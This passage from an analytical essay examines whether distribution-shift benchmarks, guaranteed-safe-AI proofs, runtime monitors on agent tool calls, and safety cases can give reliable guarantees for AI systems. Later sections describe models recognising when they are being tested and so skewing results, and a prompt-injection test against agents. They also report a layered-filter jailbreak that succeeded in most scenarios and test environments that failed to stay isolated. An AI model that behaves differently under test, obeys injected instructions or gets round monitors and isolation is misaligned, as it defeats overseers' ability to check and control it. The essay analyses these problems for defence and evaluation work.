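More recent comparisons give smaller gains. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training reached 83.8% accuracy on PACS, invariant risk minimisation 81.1% and the best method 87.3%. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a study similar to DomainBed, Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and vibration data and found mostly marginal gains. On sentiment analysis, ordinary training reached 65.6% and the best method 66.6%. The gain was larger for detecting motor faults, where accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.2%, but a model trained on the new conditions reached 99.9%. The method that was best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound was the worst at detecting motor faults.

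Results for language models are similar. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested seven standard remedies on classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The remedies changed accuracy on new datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points, while the shift had lowered one model's accuracy by 8.4 points.

On the WILDS datasets, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports that its method raised average accuracy on Camelyon17 from 88.7% to 96.7%, but raised the F1 score on iWildCam only from 31.3 to 32.7. The gain on Camelyon17 is harder to interpret because models that are otherwise equally good score so differently on that dataset. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns how pictures change between domains and trains the classifier to ignore those changes. This is closer to a contract because it specifies which changes should not matter, but the gain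 on FMoW was only about one point.

### What a benchmark can show about a guarantee

A benchmark tests a method on a few shifts, while a contract covers every shift in its uncertainty set. Suppose a method keeps its error rate below a stated limit on ten shifts drawn at random from that set. At 95% confidence, it could still exceed the limit on up to 26% of the others. The ten WILDS datasets are not a random sample, and they don't belong to any one method's set. However, a single shift can disprove a guarantee if it lies within the set and the method's error rate on it is clearly above the limit.

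Choosing a method by its average score can also give a particular user the wrong one. On Waterbirds, group DRO has lower average accuracy than ordinary training but does much better on the worst group. CLIPood performs better on average, but it comes with no stated set of distributions on which its accuracy will hold.

*Rural Readiness* (2026) studies the harder case, in which an adversary chooses the new domain, and derives upper and lower bounds on the amount of data a learner needs. Such bounds can support a guarantee, but they don't show whether real domains satisfy the theory's assumptions. Benchmarks are useful for checking that.

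### Costs in accuracy and refusals

A method can do worse than ordinary training when its assumption doesn't fit the data. On DomainNet, the largest collection in DomainBed, group DRO reached 33.7% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for ordinary training. On iWildCam, invariant risk minimisation halved the F1 score. Broad pretraining usually improves accuracy, but it needs hundreds of millions of examples, and designers may not know which conditions those examples cover.

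Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. On GeoQuery, the unanimous system gave no complete query for 41% of questions and made no observed errors, while the ordinary parser got about 9% wrong. The unanimous system is therefore better only if a wrong answer is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a missing one. That is plausible for a drug dose but not for a film recommendation. Safety filters involve a similar choice, because a very cautious filter can leave many tasks unfinished.

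### Tests that would settle the question

Designers can sometimes train a model in the ordinary way and still offer a contract. The K-fold bound and the bound for mixtures of groups apply to any model, including a pretrained network fine-tuned in the ordinary way. If ordinary training gives the lowest worst-group error rate, it also supports the best contract for mixtures of those groups. The remaining question is whether methods built around an assumption produce better models when that assumption holds.

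To learn whether a method beats ordinary training, researchers would need to test it on shifts that satisfy its stated assumption and on shifts that violate it. For group DRO, they could test on many mixtures of the training groups, including the worst group alone, and then on groups absent from training. For anchor regression, they could shift the data in the directions the anchors moved the training data, up to the stated limit, and then beyond it or in other directions. They should also search for the most harmful shift that each assumption allows, because random shifts can miss it. Ordinary training should start from the same pretrained network and use the same data, and researchers should not use labels from p* to choose settings for any method.

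If a specialised method has a lower worst-case error rate than ordinary training inside its set, its assumption is useful to designers who have good reason to believe it. They could judge from its losses outside the set how much they risk if they are wrong. If ordinary training does as well inside the set, they have no reason to use the specialised method. For pretrained networks, researchers would also have to control what the pretraining data contain, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, or they could mistake a condition seen in pretraining for a new one.

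## Whether contracts can be written for general-purpose models and agents

Researchers can compare methods on shifted data only if the model has a definite task, such as naming the animal in a picture, because they need to count its errors. People use a general-purpose language model for many different tasks, such as writing programs, summarising letters and planning holidays. As an agent, it can also take actions such as sending emails or making payments. Its designers cannot list all these uses in advance, let alone define the correct output for each. Researchers therefore disagree about whether anyone can write a useful contract for such a system.

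### Tasks without a specification

The main argument for doubt comes from Bottou's talk, which compares two questions about a drawing. The first is whether the shape is a single connected piece. Connectedness has a mathematical definition, so a programmer can write an algorithm and prove that it works for every drawing. The second is whether the shape represents a mouse. Nobody has a definition of "mousiness" to base a proof on, so engineers have to use rules of thumb or learn from examples. Bottou says that in machine learning, lots of data replace the missing specification. A compact mathematical description of the important aspects of those data would itself be a specification.

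Bottou adds that a system that could recognise the concept of a car would fulfil a stronger contract than a classifier that works well on one distribution. A car is still a car in an unusual setting, and training data never cover every input. Percy Liang also gave a talk titled *On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI*.

A contract can still specify part of a system's behaviour, even though the argument above is a good one against specifying every correct answer. For example, a bank can easily define what it means for an agent to make more than two transfers, although nobody can define a good summary of a letter.

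### Building on weak specifications

Software engineers can answer the sceptics without a full specification. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) agree that learned components have no specification in the traditional sense, but argue that this problem is not as new as it seems.

When a system combines several models without specifications, nobody can say which model is at fault for an error. For example, in one system that writes captions for pictures, one model detects objects, a second writes 500 sentences about them, and a third picks the best sentence. The system captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though the picture contained no blender. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the second model had written an odd sentence about it, and the third had chosen that sentence.

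Improving one model can even make the whole system worse. The system's caption for another picture described a teddy bear on top of a computer that wasn't there. When researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, the new caption included a person who wasn't there either. This shouldn't happen in tax software, where each part has a correct output for every input.

But most ordinary software has informal or incomplete specifications too. Telephone engineers developed call forwarding and call waiting separately, for example, and then found that the two features competed for the same call on a busy line. Kästner and colleagues describe two ways to design for such surprises:

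- *Isolation.* Apps on an Android phone can't read one another's files, and they communicate only through channels that the operating system controls.
- *Resolution.* In a self-driving car, the cruise control, the map and the emergency brake may each request a different speed. The car can always choose the lowest.

Both move the contract from the learned model to the system around it, as a safety filter does. The lowest speed is a sensible default because engineers know that driving fast is usually more dangerous than driving slowly. An agent that can do almost anything on a computer may have no comparable default. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to transfer between domains.

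### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want much stronger guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

1. A *world model* describes how the system and its environment can affect everything relevant to safety.
2. A *safety specification* states the property that the system must have.
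3. A *verifier* establishes that the system has this property in the world model.

In the braking car example from the section on safe states, the world model is the equations of motion with a limit on how much braking can be lost, the specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle, and the verifier is the calculation of the stopping distance. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to much more capable systems. The contract's assumption is that the world model is right about everything the specification depends on.

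Kästner and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt this assumption. In a house with automatic heating, fans and windows, each device changes the air that the others respond to. Specifying each device's effect on the room's temperature might require modeling aerodynamics and the layout of the house, which they call clearly unrealistic. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows for this objection, because the world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires and can overestimate what might happen where it is uncertain. To guarantee that a heater never gets hot enough to start a fire, designers need to know its maximum power and the worst-case cooling, but not how air moves through the house.

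That reply works well for heaters, but less well for an agent that talks to people. The world model would have to cover whatever people might do after reading the agent's messages. If it allowed for every possible reaction, almost no message would be provably safe, just as a car that must allow for total brake failure can never start moving.

Errors in the world model also limit what a proof can guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of serious harm is at most 0.1% a year in the world model, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important. The designers can then guarantee only that the probability is at most about 5.1%, and a better proof could not reduce this bound below 5%. Testing the model's predictions doesn't fully solve the problem. Yu (2026) points out in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that even a system with accurate predictions can make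 unsafe decisions because of errors in observation, memory, planning or execution.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding this approach through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through "gatekeepers", systems that enforce such guarantees.

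The programme has since changed direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of its plan, Ammann explains that frontier AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the pace of progress also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA dropped a planned funding round for applications such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the first priority.

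The new plan mainly aims to verify what AI systems produce, especially software. Software is easier to verify than a general-purpose model because a program can have a precise specification, and a small trusted checker can confirm a proof without relying on the AI that found it. There is a precedent in an earlier US programme called HACMS, in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter.

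However, a proof is useful only if the specification matches what people need. Ammann therefore wants people to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions while AI systems do most of the work on proofs. ARIA changed its plan because of the speed of progress and the prospects for agreement, so the change doesn't show that gatekeepers for general-purpose AI are impossible. But the programme will now provide less evidence that they are possible.

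### Contracts on an agent's actions

A less ambitious approach is to write contracts for an agent's actions rather than for the model. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to edit a file or make a payment. A separate program can inspect each call before it takes effect.

Several papers propose contracts of this kind. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets resource limits, time limits and quality requirements. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines a set of acceptable outcomes, so an agent may meet its contract by resolving a request, abstaining or passing the request to someone else. Code checks some requirements and a language model grades others, and the verdict can be pass, fail or "indeterminate". *VIGIL* (2026) enforces the rules that come with an agent's "skills", which are packages of tools and instructions. It uses an automated logic solver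 to decide whether each action would break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) separates the assumption from the guarantee, as in the contracts described so far. In one of its examples, a customer service agent can issue refunds. The contract assumes that another service provides valid authorisation information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

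Their system, ContrAgent, uses a logic with symbols for time. In this logic, G means "at every step" and U means "until". Two of its rules are

G(number of transfers ≤ 2)

and

(no refund U policy check) or G(no refund).

The first limits an agent to two transfers. The second requires a policy check before any refund, but no check if the agent never issues a refund.

ContrAgent works in four steps:

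1. A language model translates written policies into formulas, and people review them.
2. Software turns each formula into a monitor that keeps track of the agent's actions.
3. Before a tool call takes effect, the monitor checks whether it would permanently break a rule.
4. If it would, the monitor blocks the call and tells the agent why, for example that it must check the policy first.

A monitor that looked at each call separately could not enforce the limit of two transfers, because the third transfer may be identical to the first. Blocking can't enforce some rules, such as a rule that every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because the agent could still send the confirmation at any point before the session ends. ContrAgent can only remind the agent to send one, and record a failure if the session ends without it.

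### How well the monitors work

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. The rules allowed what the customer wanted in some tasks and forbade it in others.

| Safeguard | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
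| Rules added to the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker agent, adding the rules to the instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, the weaker agent completed fewer allowed tasks, 68% under ContrAgent.

These conditions favoured ContrAgent, because the benchmark provides explicit rules to turn into contracts. When Xiao and colleagues applied the same contracts to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models, the contracts caught only 75% of them. The researchers attribute the misses to gaps in what the contracts cover, not to mistakes in reading the agents' actions. Xiao and Liu are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so independent tests would be valuable.

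Another test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that the agent reads. ContrAgent blocked actions whose target, such as an email address, came from untrusted text and was not on a list of legitimate targets. Across recorded runs of 22 models, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. The list came partly from the benchmark's description of each task, which a company using an agent would not normally have. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only changed the agent's reply.

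The results also depend on which rules the designers include. In a third test, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the area. When success also required following every rule, the figure fell to 0% in all three areas. In nearly all its successful runs, the model had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. We therefore can't learn much from a count of violations unless we know how much each rule matters.

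When a rule about actions is clear, a monitor that enforces it offers a better contract than most contracts for prediction. For example, a limit of two transfers holds for any input and any test distribution, provided every transfer goes through the monitor and the software reports it correctly. But the monitor can't prevent harmful advice, or harm from a combination of actions that nobody thought to forbid.

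### Several agents with the same weaknesses

The Agent Behavioral Contracts framework gives each agent a contract with two requirements, each of which must hold with probability at least p. First, the agent must break no hard rule during a session. Second, it may break soft rules, but if the share of them that it meets falls below 1 − δ, it must recover within k steps.

The first version of the framework calculated the reliability of a group of agents by multiplying the reliabilities of its members, which is correct only if their failures are independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent passed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed.

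Suppose each agent fails on 10% of tasks. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks. With a 90% overlap, both fail on about 9.5%, so the second agent provides very little protection as a reviewer. Replacing the second agent with a different model reduced the dependence, but choosing a model from another company made no significant further difference.

Designers can avoid assuming independence by adding up the failure rates. If four agents each fail on 10% of tasks, all four must succeed on at least 60%. But if each fails on 25%, this method guarantees nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by measuring how often agents succeed together. For one group of four stages, adding more of these measurements raised the guaranteed success rate from 25% to 41%. That is still low, but it doesn't depend on the independence assumption, which the data contradict.

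### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and researchers are now adapting them to frontier AI.

Unlike a contract, a safety case has to give reasons for believing its assumptions. It can combine several kinds of evidence. A case for a payment agent, for example, might include a proof that the monitor blocks payments without approval, tests of whether every payment goes through the monitor, and records of how carefully people review requests. Safety cases therefore suit general-purpose systems better, since a single proof is unlikely to be enough for them. However, people have to judge whether a safety case is convincing, while a program can check whether an agent broke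 a contract by making a third transfer.

In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold while it sought "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also kept many other workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements. A reviewer could check each security requirement separately, much like a precondition, but would need a safety case to explain what evidence of alignment would be enough, and why.

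### When a model can recognise a test

Safety cases for general-purpose models rely heavily on tests, so they depend on a model behaving in use as it did when tested. A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognized it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. Awareness alone doesn't prove that a model behaves differently, but it makes good test results harder to interpret.

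Suppose a model causes harm in 5% of real uses. In tests, it causes harm at the same rate when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.2 × 5% = 1%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't correct this underestimate, so designers would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from real use.

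Tests can also miss failures simply because they are shorter than the tasks a model is later given. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks. They observed failures that the tests before release had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access. OpenAI explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. For instance, if each step independently has a 0.01% chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one is about 1% over a test of 100 steps but 63% over 10,000 steps.

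### When isolation fails

Developers often test dangerous abilities in environments they believe are isolated from the outside world. In July 2026, a breach during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its test environments had not been isolated, though it had believed they were.

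These failures affect ContrAgent's guarantee as well as testing, because the guarantee assumes that the software around the agent reports every event correctly. Xiao and colleagues treat protecting that software as out of scope. An agent that found another way to send a payment could break the two-transfer limit without the monitor detecting it.

Developers should therefore treat isolation as a guarantee that needs its own evidence. Help Net Security reported that after the breach, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them and expanded monitoring. Checking isolation is more practical than checking whether a model's answers are still right, because an unauthorized network connection is a breach whatever the agent's purpose.

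### What would settle the disagreement

The best evidence for the proponents would be a general-purpose system with a contract that independent attackers try hard to break and can't. The contract would have to rule out a harm that matters, under an assumption that users can check, and the system would have to remain useful.

Current tests of safeguards suggest how this might work. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reports on its *News* page that it tested four frontier models under identical conditions in July 2026. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Attackers also need to know how the defences work and adapt to them. In a 2025 experiment, FAR.AI attacked a system protected by several layers of filters. Conventional attacks never succeeded, but an attack that defeated the layers one at a time succeeded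 in 71% of catastrophic scenarios.

As with random tests of a network, a series of failed attacks puts an upper bound on the success rate only for attacks of the same kind. A single successful attack disproves a contract that promises no failures.

ARIA's 2026 funding call includes one track for building verified components and another for attacking them. This should produce good evidence about contracts for software. For general-purpose agents, the most promising candidates are narrow rules about actions, such as no payment without approval. Developers could publish such a rule with its assumptions, let outside teams attack the whole system, and keep testing it in real use. They should also record harms that broke no rule. If such harms were still common after designers had added many rules, that would support the sceptics' view that the important part of the specification is missing.
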